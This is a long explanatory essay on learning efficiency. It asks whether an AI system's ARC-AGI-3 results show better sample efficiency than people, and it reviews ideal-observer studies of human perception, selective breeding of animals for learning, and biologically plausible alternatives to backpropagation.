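Whether Astra is more sample efficient than people depends on when measurement begins. Counting from the first move of a game, Astra learned from about half as many actions as the median player, but counting from the start of pretraining, it used vastly more data than any person. Astra's weights also don't change during a game. Training by backpropagation ended beforehand, and the trained network learned the game using the history of play in its memory. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 therefore show that training on a huge amount of data can produce a network that learns small games very quickly, but they don't show that the training method is efficient.

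Astra may also have practised on similar games. Developers have known the format since the release and can generate many games of the same general kind. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, in which a model works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model only numbers, without saying which colours they stood for. The model still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, so it had probably seen much of this material in training.

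The earlier tests also show how much a suitable prior can help. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats the puzzles of the first test as pictures and solves them with a network built for images. The network did about as well as other recent methods, although it was far smaller than most systems based on language models. The right design may therefore replace much of the enormous training that a language model needs.

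A private set of puzzle games called *Witness* offers some evidence about the effect of practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common rules, Opus 5 described the hidden rules correctly before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created the games, says this is what we would expect if the model had trained on similar games, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on. The result is also only for Opus 5, and Astra may generalise better. *Witness* (2026) compares programs with members of the research team who hadn't seen the rules, so its human baseline is less representative than ARC Prize's.

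The action count also leaves out the computation behind each move, so a program can examine thousands of possibilities before making a move that ARC Prize counts as one action. Astra's run at 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted. Prices are a poor measure of FLOP, and the fee mostly paid for people's time, but nobody has shown that Astra used as little computation as the players' brains.

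People may not have tried to save actions either. ARC Prize paid them for attending and gave them $5 for each game they completed, so they had good reason to finish quickly but little reason to avoid unnecessary clicks. If trying something takes one second and thinking it through takes ten, it makes sense to try it. A version of the test that paid people for using fewer actions and limited the program's computation per move would show how much of Astra's lead remains.

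## How close brains come to ideal learning on natural tasks

ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people, so even a clear win for a machine doesn't show how well a perfect learner would have done. Vision researchers have instead measured people's statistical efficiency by comparing them with an ideal observer, which makes the best possible judgement from the same noisy picture. They did this first for seeing and later for learning. Biologists have also bred animals to test whether they could learn better than they normally do.

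### How much of a picture people use

The British physiologist Horace Barlow pioneered these measurements. In a typical experiment, a person makes a judgement about a noisy picture, such as whether a cloud of dots is symmetrical. The experimenter added the noise, so he can work out how often an ideal observer would be right. He then converts both scores into d′, which measures how far apart the two possible answers are, in units of the noise. According to *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*, a study of how people judge average size, efficiency is

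(d′ of the person / d′ of the ideal observer)².

Researchers square the ratio because d′ grows with the square root of the number of observations. A person with 50% efficiency therefore does as well as an ideal observer who saw half the dots.

People do well on some of these tasks. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* cites an efficiency of 50% for detecting symmetry, and one as high as 83% (with a standard error of 15 points) for noticing a small increase in contrast. Such high figures also rule out some theories of how people decide. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the left-hand patch is brighter could always choose left in such cases, or choose it only 70% of the time. The second strategy wastes so much information that, at the performance level of the contrast experiment, it would limit efficiency to at most 44%.

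Efficiency is lower for motion, at about 30% when people have to detect dots moving together. *Influence of Correspondence Noise and Spatial Scaling on the Upper Limit* suggests this is partly because a person's visual system can't rearrange its motion detectors for each experiment. A model of motion vision did much better when its detectors were in the best positions for the display. This loss comes from how the eye and brain are laid out, so it would remain even if the person's learning algorithm were perfect.

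### Combining sight and touch

People come even closer to the ideal when they combine two senses. In one experiment, people judged the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall by sight, touch or both. They could reliably tell two ridges apart by touch alone when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight alone, they needed a difference of only 4%, but this rose to 20% as the researchers added noise to the image.

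An ideal observer averages the two senses and gives more weight to the more reliable one. If T_V and T_H are the smallest differences a person can detect by vision and by touch, the weight on vision should be

w_V = T_H² / (T_V² + T_H²).

With a clear image, this gives 0.085²/(0.04² + 0.085²), or about 82%, and with the noisiest image, about 15%. The formula also predicts that people will do better with both senses than with either alone. With the noisiest image, for example, they should detect a difference of about 7.8%, slightly smaller than they could by touch alone. People's judgements closely matched both predictions. The amount of noise changed unpredictably from one trial to the next, so people must have adjusted the weights within the second or so that each ridge was present.

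Later results are mostly similar. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, found that people who hold a disc between finger and thumb combine two kinds of touch almost ideally. *Optimal integration of intraneural somatosensory feedback with visual information* reports the same for one person who received artificial signals through a nerve, a kind of input that none of our ancestors had. But Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, found that when people used a cursor to enclose objects on a screen, the weights they gave the cues shifted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* notes that the evidence for ideal perception has come mainly from tasks in which people combine two cues.

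The ideal observer in the ridge experiment was a less demanding standard than Barlow's, which made perfect use of everything in the picture, because it was limited to the imprecise information from the person's own eyes and fingers. People can therefore be nearly ideal at combining two senses even if each sense loses a lot of information.

More importantly, neither kind of experiment measures how quickly people learn. An adult has spent decades looking at objects while holding them, long enough to learn how reliable her vision is in poor light. If her learning algorithm were ten times less efficient, she might have reached the same weights at age twenty instead of two, and the experiment would give the same result. To measure learning, researchers have to give people something new to learn and compare each step with what an ideal learner would do.

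### People against an ideal learner

Eckstein, Abbey and colleagues (2004), in *Perceptual learning through optimization of attentional weighting*, designed such an experiment. A faint target appeared in one of eight places in a noisy picture, and people had to say where. The target was one of four elongated blobs, which differed in orientation and in whether they were lighter or darker than the background. It stayed the same for four trials in a row, and after each trial people found out where it had been, so they could work out which blob they were looking for and do better on the next trial.

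An ideal learner starts by giving each of the four possible targets a probability of 25%. After each trial, it looks at where the target was and multiplies each probability by how well that target fits what it saw there. Suppose the true target always fits four times as well as each of the others. Its probability rises to 57% (4/7) after one trial, 84% (16/19) after two, and 96% (64/67) after three.

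People learned within four trials, which took less than a minute. They improved most between the first trial and the second, but so did the ideal learner, so this pattern comes from the task rather than from the brain. People's efficiency fell by 23.3% over the four trials, which shows that they learned less well than the ideal learner. Poor eyesight doesn't explain the drop, because it affects the first trial as much as the fourth.

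Eckstein and colleagues identify one clear cause. People relied more on their own previous answers than on the feedback, and they learned nothing after a wrong answer. The feedback is just as informative then, because it still shows where the target was. In the example above, a learner who ignored the feedback after one error in three trials would reach 84% instead of 96%.

This looks like a fault in the learning rule, but it may be a habit that works well outside the laboratory, where someone who looks in the wrong place rarely finds out immediately where the right one was. If so, the habit would be part of people's prior, and they might lose it with enough practice.

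### Learning the direction of motion

People fell much further behind when they had to learn about motion. Trenti, Barraza and Eckstein (2010), in *Learning motion*, showed three people, one of whom was an author, four patches of moving dots. Three patches moved at a medium speed, and people had to say whether the fourth was faster or slower. They then found out where that odd patch had been. The odd patch moved in the same general direction for four trials, so anyone who learned the direction could ignore the other patches. Each person did this 1,000 times.

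People's answers improved by 15% to 31% over the four trials, more than in earlier experiments with blobs or faces. But the ideal learner could identify the direction of motion perfectly after a single trial, so people's efficiency fell by 76% to 87% between the first trial and the fourth, the largest drop in any of these experiments. Someone who looked only at the raw improvement would have concluded that people are especially good at learning about motion.

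The researchers tried to reproduce this shortfall by adding faults to the ideal learner:

- It sometimes forgot which patch the feedback had pointed to. The resulting learning curve had the wrong shape, and people said they could easily remember the place.
- It learned only after correct answers, as people seemed to do in the earlier experiment. This wasn't enough to explain anyone's results.
- It had a noisy memory of the way the dots had moved. This was enough to explain one person's results, and together with the second fault it explained the other two's.

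Trenti and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall mainly to poor memory. The dots had disappeared by the time the feedback arrived, so people had to learn from their memory of them. But the model fit the results only if that memory was extremely poor. The noise it added to each dot's remembered direction had a standard deviation of 83 to 93 degrees, about a right angle. The researchers chose the amount of noise to match each person's answers, so the good fit shows only that poor memory could cause the shortfall.

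Whether a bad memory counts against the brain's learning algorithm depends on what the algorithm includes. The rule for updating beliefs could be perfect even if the brain remembers the evidence imprecisely. But if the algorithm is everything that turns experience into changed behaviour, it includes storing the evidence until the feedback arrives, and a computer with a camera could store the dots exactly.

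People did better in a 2009 study, mentioned by Trenti and colleagues, in which they learned which face to look for about as well as an ideal learner would. Recognising faces mattered to our ancestors and people practise it every day, so their prior and their memory may suit it unusually well. In all these tasks, the learner only has to choose among a few possibilities, so the experiments don't show how close people come to the ideal when they learn a language or the layout of a town.

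### What practice changes

Experiments with longer practice show that people can take days to learn something an ideal learner could pick up almost immediately. In *Signal but not noise changes with perceptual learning*, Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) asked people to identify ten unfamiliar faces hidden in visual noise, in six sessions of 775 trials each within ten days. A similar experiment used ten meaningless textures, in four sessions within seven days. Performance rose by up to 400%.

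The researchers wanted to know whether practice made people's brains less noisy or helped them use the picture better. They used a simple model in which the contrast energy E that a person needs to recognise a face is

E = k(N_e + N_i).

N_e is the noise in the picture, N_i is the noise in the person's own visual system, and k gets smaller as the person makes better use of the picture. If practice reduces N_i, it should help mostly when the picture is clear, because in a noisy picture N_e is much larger than N_i. If practice reduces k, it should help by the same factor at every level of noise, which is what happened.

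As a check on the result, four other people saw the same noisy pictures twice without being told of the repeat. Any difference between a person's two answers to the same picture had to come from noise within that person. Practice made people more accurate but no more consistent than their accuracy predicted, so their internal noise hadn't changed.

The ideal observer in this task compares the picture with an exact template of each face and chooses the best match. People evidently start with poor templates and improve them. *Perceptual learning improves efficiency by re-tuning the decision 'template' for position discrimination* (2004) measured which parts of a picture influenced people's answers, and found that their templates came steadily closer to the ideal one as they practised.

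Researchers disagree about how practice affects noise. Dosher and Lu (1998), in *Perceptual learning reflects external noise filtering and internal noise reduction*, also found that practice helped at every level of noise, by a factor of two or more. They concluded that people had learned both to filter out noise in the picture and to reduce some of their own internal noise. Gold and colleagues explained the same pattern of results differently because they started from a different model of the visual system.

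After each trial, Gold and colleagues showed people a screen with clear pictures of all ten faces and asked them to click on the right one. An ideal learner with a perfect memory could have made its templates from the first of these screens, but people saw the faces thousands of times and were still improving days later. Part of the reason must again be memory, since nobody can memorise ten faces in such detail at a glance.

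Practice does not seem to reduce some errors. In *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance*, Szpiro, Burlingham and colleagues (2025) found that people became better at telling things apart, even though those things still looked distorted to them.

### Rewards and probabilities that change

Learning is harder when the world changes, because evidence goes out of date. Researchers often study this with *reversal learning*, in which an animal learns that one option brings a reward and then the experimenter switches the rewards. Foley, Marjoram and Nuzhdin (2017) explain in *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition* that many animals change how fast they learn as they gain experience, which the simplest models of learning don't allow.

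How quickly an ideal learner gives up on an option depends on how often it expects the world to change. Suppose one of two feeders gives a bird food on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the two occasionally swap. After a long run of successes at the left-hand feeder, the bird's odds that this is the good one level off at about 7 to 1 if the feeders swap after one visit in ten, and at about 750 to 1 if they swap after one visit in a thousand. Each visit without food divides the odds by four, so the bird should leave after two failures in a row in the first case and after five in the second. A bird from a stable forest would look like a slow learner in a laboratory where the feeders often swap, even if it followed Bayes' rule exactly.

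When people learn about probabilities, they respond to the right factors but often by the wrong amount. In *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making*, 35 people combined what they had learned from earlier trials with new, unreliable evidence. Like an ideal learner, they relied more on the new evidence when it was better and when their earlier knowledge was vaguer. But the weight they gave it differed from the ideal in three of the four conditions. When the same people repeated the task later, the average weight had hardly changed (0.63 and 0.65), so the errors probably weren't just chance.

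*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* tested whether people who had learned to give less weight to the less reliable of two kinds of evidence could extend this to a third, even less reliable kind. An ideal learner would immediately give the third kind even less weight. The study found no statistically significant evidence that people did this, and practice on the new trials didn't clearly help. They may have memorised a separate response for each familiar kind of evidence instead of learning how much to trust it, although the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

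A learner can also fall short by collecting the wrong evidence. In *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, people uncovered small parts of a hidden pattern by looking at them, then had to say what type of pattern it was. The places they chose were 2.48 times less informative than those chosen by an ideal program. But the program had a half to a third as much visual noise as people, no bias and perfect control over where it looked. The researchers say that people may have had a poor strategy, or a good one limited by their vision and eye movements.

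### Breeding flies that learn better

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected flies for better learning over 51 generations. They let flies lay eggs on an orange-flavoured or a pineapple-flavoured surface, and added bitter quinine to one of them. Several hours later the flies could choose again, without the quinine. Flies that still avoided the previously bitter flavour had more offspring in the next generation.

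Learning improved markedly within 20 generations, while unselected lines kept in the same conditions learned about as poorly as their ancestors. According to unpublished results, the selected flies also did better at several other learning tasks, so the improvement was probably not limited to fruit and quinine. The task is fairly natural for a fly. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* (Zrelec, Zini and colleagues, 2013) found that flies released in a large greenhouse preferred the smell of whichever fruit had previously tasted good.

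In *Genetically idiosyncratic responses of Drosophila melanogaster populations to selection*, Kawecki and Mery (2006) crossed five of the selected lines with one another and found that the lines hadn't all become better learners through the same genetic changes.

Other species have also responded to selection for learning, including rats, bees and blowflies. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes parasitic wasps that learned whether to expect hosts on a yellow or a blue background. The researchers tested them a day later and bred only from those that chose the right colour. All four selected lines improved within ten generations, while four lines bred from randomly chosen wasps showed no consistent change.

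Selecting animals for learning doesn't always improve it. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that selecting flies for learning in a maze had no effect on their learning but changed how they climbed. A fly's score in a maze depends partly on how it moves.

### What better learning cost the flies

The flies that learned better had larvae that did less well when they had to compete for food, and as adults they had shorter lives. These disadvantages appeared whether or not the flies ever used their ability to learn, so they must come from having the ability. Using it seems to be harmful too, since forming long-term memories also shortened flies' lives.

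Kawecki (2010), in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, concludes from a decade of experiments that fruit flies have the genetic potential to learn substantially better than they do, and suggests that they haven't evolved to do so partly because better learning has drawbacks.

A simple calculation shows how selection can stop far short of the best possible learning. Suppose we rate a fly's learning from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best its biology allows. A fly with rating L lays 10√L more eggs because of what it learns, but loses 10L eggs because of the resources the ability uses. A fly rated 1 gains 10 eggs and loses 10, so it does no better than one that learns nothing. Flies lay the most eggs at a rating of 0.25, where they gain 5 and lose 2.5. If food became plentiful and the loss fell by half, to 5L, they would lay the most at a rating of 1. Natural selection would keep flies at 0.25 while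 food was scarce, but a breeder who selected for learning could quickly produce better learners.

The quick response to selective breeding in real flies and wasps suggests that ordinary animals are at a compromise of this kind. Breeding could also improve learning by removing harmful mutations, which constantly arise in any population, and this wouldn't have to make any other trait worse. But the shorter lives and weaker larvae fit the idea of a compromise better.

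### Learning the right things more easily

Breeding can also change a prior. The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens paired a bad taste with either a colour or a smell for dozens of generations of flies. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know at birth, reports that the flies became better at learning whichever kind of association had been more reliable for their ancestors. Prepared learning, such as the rat's tendency to link illness to food, can therefore evolve in a laboratory within a few years.

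This makes the results of Mery and Kawecki's experiment harder to interpret. Their flies could have evolved a better way of learning in general, or just a stronger expectation that flavours are worth remembering. The flies' improvement on other tasks favours the first explanation, but a broad prior could also help with several tasks.

A faster learner isn't necessarily a better one either. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats learning speed and memory length as settings that evolution adjusts to suit each species' environment. Avoiding oranges for days after one bitter meal helps a fly if oranges stay bitter, but leaves it hungry if that orange was an exception. Selection in Mery and Kawecki's experiment favoured flies that still remembered the quinine after several hours, so part of what evolved may be settings suited to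 the experiment rather than a better learning algorithm.

### Guppies with larger brains

Breeding animals for larger brains gives even less direct evidence about learning algorithms. The biologist Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. According to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, they could weigh a fish's brain only after killing it, so they let each pair breed first and then chose which offspring to keep based on the parents' brains. They did this in three separate populations, each starting with 75 pairs.

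*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9% difference in brain size between the large-brained and small-brained lines after only two generations. By the fifth generation, the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons.

*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task. The paper defends this result against the biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, who doubted that it showed that larger brains learn better. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males also learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males.

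But large-brained and small-brained fish used similar strategies when the rewarded option kept changing. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* describes this test of 96 females from these lines.

The fish also differed in temperament. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) found that fish with larger brains had more proactive personalities. A bolder fish may explore a maze sooner and so find the way sooner, even if it learns no more from each turn. Similarly, the mice without a neocortex were slower in the labyrinth mainly because they explored less efficiently.

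Even if the large-brained guppies did learn better, they may have used the same algorithm, since a larger network can learn more from the same data. The guppies are therefore better evidence about how much extra neurons help than about whether a better learning algorithm exists.

None of the breeding experiments compared an animal with an ideal learner, so they don't show how far an ordinary brain falls short of one. Breeders can produce a fly that remembers quinine for longer, but probably not one with an exact memory of everything it has tasted.

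## What biological constraints cost the brain's learning rule

Engineers can remove a biological constraint from an artificial network and measure how much better it learns, whereas breeders are limited to what living cells can do. Such experiments could help to check Davidson and Houlden's guess of a 3- to 100-fold gain. Most research on these constraints concerns local learning rules, in which a synapse responds only to the signals that reach it, because such a synapse doesn't seem able to run backpropagation.

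### How backpropagation assigns credit

When a network makes a mistake, its learning rule has to work out which connections were responsible. This is the *credit assignment* problem. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water, perhaps because of an ear injury.

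Suppose the bear's expectations come from a tiny network. The input x stands for the sight of the river, h is a single hidden unit, and there are two outputs:

h = ax, sound = bh, smell = ch.

All three weights start at 1, so when the bear sees the river (x = 1), both outputs are 1. The correct outputs were 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation then does the following:

1. It subtracts each output from its correct value, which gives an error of −1 for sound and 0 for smell.
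2. It sends these errors back to the hidden unit and multiplies each by the weight it passes through. The hidden unit's error is b × (−1) + c × 0 = −1.
3. It changes each weight by the step size, times the error of the unit the connection leads to, times the activity of the unit it comes from. With a step size of 0.2, a and b both fall to 0.8, and c stays at 1.

The next time the bear sees the river, h is 0.8, the sound output is 0.64 and the smell output is 0.8. The bear rightly expects the sound less than before. But because both expectations depend on a, it also expects the smell less, even though it was right about the smell. Song and colleagues call this kind of side effect *interference*.

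In a deeper network, the program repeats the second step layer by layer, so that a connection far from the output gets its own error.

### Why a brain seems unable to do the same

The second step uses the weights b and c in reverse. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need separate return connections and would have to keep their strengths matched to the forward connections as those changed. Researchers call this the *weight transport problem*. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro et al., 2018) lists it as one of the two most serious objections to the idea that brains use backpropagation. The other is that the errors have to travel back without affecting the activity of the units they reach, which isn't how known feedback in the brain works.

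Timing is also a problem. Backpropagation runs the network forwards, stores the activity of every unit, and only then sends the errors back. Bartunov and colleagues know of no evidence that clearly supports such separate phases in the brain. Knoche adds that the brain has no obvious counterpart to the way backpropagation coordinates updates across many layers.

Brains also lack weight sharing, which is largely separate from backpropagation but helps artificial networks a great deal in vision. Suppose a network detects edges in a grey picture with a 3 by 3 pixel detector, which has nine weights. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 places to look. With weight sharing, the network learns the same nine weights from all of them. Without it, the network has to learn a separate set of nine for each place, about 450,000 weights in total, using only the data from that place. To share weights,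 a brain would have to keep thousands of synapses at precisely the same strength, and there is no evidence that it can.

### What the brain might do instead

*Feedback alignment* keeps the return connections but gives them fixed, random strengths. In the bear's network, the hidden unit might receive an error of −0.3 instead of −1, which has the right sign but the wrong size. If the random strength had the opposite sign, the first changes to a would increase the error. The method can still work because the forward weights often adjust during training until the random feedback becomes useful. It solves the weight transport problem but still sends errors along a separate path.

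In *predictive coding*, the hidden units change their activity before any weight changes. Each unit has an expected activity, based on the layer before it, and an error, which is the difference between its actual and expected activity. In the bear's network, we fix the input at 1 and the outputs at their correct values of 0 and 1. The hidden unit then settles at whatever activity makes the total squared error smallest:

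E = ½[(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²].

The minimum is at h = 2/3. The errors are now −1/3 at the hidden unit, −2/3 for sound and +1/3 for smell. Each weight changes by the step size times the error at one end times the activity at the other, as before. With a step size of 0.2, a falls to 0.93, b falls to 0.91 and c rises to 1.04. The next time the bear sees the river, the sound output is 0.85 and the smell output is 0.97.

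The rise in c nearly offsets the fall in a, which greatly reduces interference. Predictive coding has also corrected less of the error than backpropagation did, but a larger step fixes this. With a step size of 0.5, the sound output falls to 0.65, about as far as with backpropagation, while the smell output falls only to 0.93, compared with 0.8 for backpropagation.

Each weight change in predictive coding uses only signals available at that connection. But the hidden unit still needs feedback through connections that match b and c to settle. Song and colleagues reply that if the forward and return connections start out equal, they stay equal, because the rule changes both by the same amount. If they start out different, gradually weakening all synapses could remove the difference.

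*Equilibrium propagation* also lets a network settle. In its basic form, the network settles twice, once freely and once with its outputs pushed slightly towards the correct answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the two states. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) explains that as the push gets smaller, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. A network could therefore approximate backpropagation without a separate path for errors.

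### Tests on the same pictures

Bartunov and colleagues were the first to test such rules on ImageNet, where a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Besides feedback alignment, they tried *target propagation*, which trains a second set of connections to run the network's computation in reverse and gives each layer a target. They chose network layouts that suited target propagation, then tuned the settings for each rule separately.

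Some of the rules nearly matched backpropagation on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. All of the rules did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. The table shows how often each network's first guess was wrong and includes results from a later test by Kerjan and colleagues.

| Test | Learning rule | Weight sharing | Wrong first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
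| Bartunov and colleagues, 2018 | Target propagation (best version) | No | 98.3% |
| Bartunov and colleagues, 2018 | Feedback alignment | No | 93.1% |
| Bartunov and colleagues, 2018 | Backpropagation | No | 71.4% |
| Bartunov and colleagues, 2018 | Backpropagation | Yes | 63.9% |
| Kerjan and colleagues, 2026 | Equilibrium propagation | Yes | 33.8% |
| Kerjan and colleagues, 2026 | Backpropagation | Yes | 32.4% |

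In the 2018 results, the network trained with backpropagation got 36% of pictures right with weight sharing and 29% without it. Weight sharing helped less on CIFAR-10.

Bartunov and colleagues said it was too early to conclude that target propagation could never do well on ImageNet, since researchers had spent years finding network layouts and settings that suit backpropagation. A few months later, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) argued for a more hopeful conclusion.

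Progress since then has come largely from networks that settle. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports two changes that nearly closed the performance gap between deep predictive coding networks and networks trained with backpropagation. One of its networks had 15 hidden layers and learned Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 categories. Sankar Vinayak E P (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 13-layer network, about the same as a similar network trained with backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks, and identifies large datasets such as ImageNet as the main challenge.

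In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues met that challenge by using equilibrium propagation to train a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-sized ImageNet images. Its error rate was only about 1.5 percentage points higher than that of the same network trained with backpropagation. Both networks went through the images 50 times, so equilibrium propagation was nearly as sample-efficient as backpropagation.

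Training took 18 days on one graphics processor, 12 times as long as the 36 hours backpropagation needed. A version that used less computation took 10 days, and its first guess was wrong 34.7% of the time. The researchers think better software could make training faster. Much of the extra computation goes into simulating how the network settles, which a physical system might do by itself. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks could run efficiently on such hardware, and Bartunov and colleagues doubt that a brain has time to settle when it needs to act quickly.

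The network also used weight sharing. Bartunov and colleagues had proposed a harder test, in which a learning rule has to do well on difficult tasks without weight sharing, as a brain must. The 2026 result shows that a network can replace backpropagation's error signals with little loss of accuracy, but not that it can do so under all of biology's constraints at once.

### When a local rule learns faster

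The researchers in these tests treated backpropagation as the standard to match. Song and colleagues argue that the brain does something better, which they call *prospective configuration*. Neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and then the synapses change to make that activity permanent. The predictive coding version of the bear's network works this way. Song and colleagues think that researchers who keep the push on the outputs tiny to imitate backpropagation give up the main advantage of letting a network settle.

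They compared predictive coding with backpropagation in conditions that animals often face, and predictive coding learned faster or made fewer errors when:

- the weights changed after every example, instead of after a batch of examples
- there were few examples of each category
- training switched back and forth between two tasks, which makes networks forget
- half of the categories regularly swapped labels
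- the network learned from reward, for instance to balance a pole on a moving cart.

It also learned faster in a 15-layer network trained on only 60 pictures per category, and its advantage grew as networks got deeper. The researchers searched for the best step size for each rule separately, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

The networks were very small, though. Most had 32 or 64 units in each hidden layer and classified small grayscale images of clothing. The hardest image test used CIFAR-10 and a network with weight sharing. Song and colleagues say they avoided larger networks for the clothing task because these get more than 95% right whichever rule trains them. This may mean only that the task is too easy to reveal a difference. But it could also mean that larger networks need the better rule less, in which case its advantage may be smaller in a network as large as the brain.

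Predictive coding also used more computation for each example, because the simulated networks usually took about 60 steps to settle before each change in their weights. The extra computation might be worthwhile for an animal that rarely gets a second chance to learn about a predator, but it might not be for a company with plenty of text and high electricity costs.

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, worked out when predictive coding's advantage over backpropagation should be largest. Backpropagation changes each layer as if the others would stay the same, and the combined changes can move the output in the wrong direction. This happens most in networks that are deep, narrow or already trained. Predictive coding partly corrects the problem, and can correct it completely for a single example if each layer has its own suitable step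 size, although Oliviers and colleagues consider the required calculation biologically implausible. Their proofs cover only linear networks, whose units just multiply and add, and their experiments were small.

Engineers can already make these corrections on a computer using the *natural gradient*, but it requires heavy calculations in large networks. Even if the brain's rule learns from fewer examples than ordinary backpropagation, some other rule that a computer can run might do at least as well.

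Song and colleagues also looked for signs of prospective configuration in people. In one earlier experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was more likely to bring a reward. When an option disappointed them, brain scans suggested that they expected less from it and more from the other. A network with a single hidden unit reproduced this pattern when it learned by predictive coding, but not when it learned by backpropagation. This result fits the theory, but researchers had already explained the same data with Bayesian models, and many other learning rules might reproduce the pattern too.

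### Hinton's suggestion

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, has suggested that it might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, which is nearly the opposite of what Song and colleagues argue. He reasoned in interviews in 2023 that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person.

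His comparison suggests that backpropagation is very good at storing knowledge in a limited number of connections. If GPT-4 knew 500 times as much as a person and had a hundredth as many connections, it stored 50,000 times as much knowledge in each one. But by Patel's estimates, leading models also train on at least 50,000 times as much text as a person encounters by adulthood. On these figures, a model that knew 500 times as much as a person would have learned at most a hundredth as much from each word.

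Both results are very rough. Nobody has a good measure of how much a person knows, and Hinton's comparison leaves out skills such as walking and recognising faces. A synapse may also hold more or less than one parameter does. But the calculation shows why we can't rank the two algorithms by how much knowledge they store per connection.

A system with few connections and vast amounts of data has to compress what it learns because it can't store everything. A system with many connections and little data has plenty of room, but has to learn as much as possible from each experience without drawing false conclusions. Knoche thinks brains evolved under the second condition, since an animal's lifespan limits its experience, while a larger brain only requires more energy. An excellent learning rule for such a brain could still waste most of its storage.

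Hinton's argument would be stronger if backpropagation also did better in a large network with little data, but the evidence so far gives some reason to doubt that it does. With the usual settings, Kim and colleagues' large networks memorised their small training text. Song and colleagues' small networks learned better by predictive coding than by backpropagation when examples were scarce. But nobody has compared the two rules in a network with close to 100 trillion connections.

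### Neurons in a dish and a game of Pong

Testing living neurons avoids the need to guess the brain's learning rule. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues grew human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. The electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in certain parts of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss, because the researchers theorised that neurons change their activity to make their input more predictable. The cultures' play improved within minutes, whereas control cultures without this feedback did not improve in the same way.

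Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues later compared these cultures with three standard deep reinforcement learning programs, DQN, A2C and PPO. They limited the programs to about as much play as the neurons had, and gave them information about the game in several forms, in case full pictures put them at a disadvantage. The cultures improved faster than all three programs.

This is some evidence that real neurons can learn from very little experience, but it is a weak test of their learning rule:

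- DQN, A2C and PPO usually train for far longer. The comparison didn't include programs designed to learn from little play, such as EfficientZero V2.
- The neurons improved only modestly and remained poor players, so the result concerns the first small gains rather than how soon a learner plays well.
- The researchers chose how to signal the ball's position and which neurons moved the paddle, and these choices may have made the game easier for the cultures.
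- Neurons in a dish lack the brain's layout, senses and rewards, so a whole brain might learn much better or use different rules.

Other neuroscientists, including Fuat Balcı and colleagues in 2023, criticised the original paper, mainly for describing the cultures as intelligent and sentient. The cultures could have learned something without being either. Kagan also works for Cortical Labs, which sells computers containing living neurons, and this is another reason for independent researchers to repeat the comparison.

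### Beating a proposed rule isn't beating the brain

Feedback alignment did much worse than backpropagation in the networks tested on ImageNet. This would show that backpropagation is better than the brain's rule only if the brain used feedback alignment, and nobody knows what rule the brain uses. Knoche doubts that rules designed for slow, noisy cells will have any advantage on graphics processors, and says that none has matched backpropagation on the largest tasks. That is a good reason for companies to keep using backpropagation, but it doesn't show how well the brain's own rule works.

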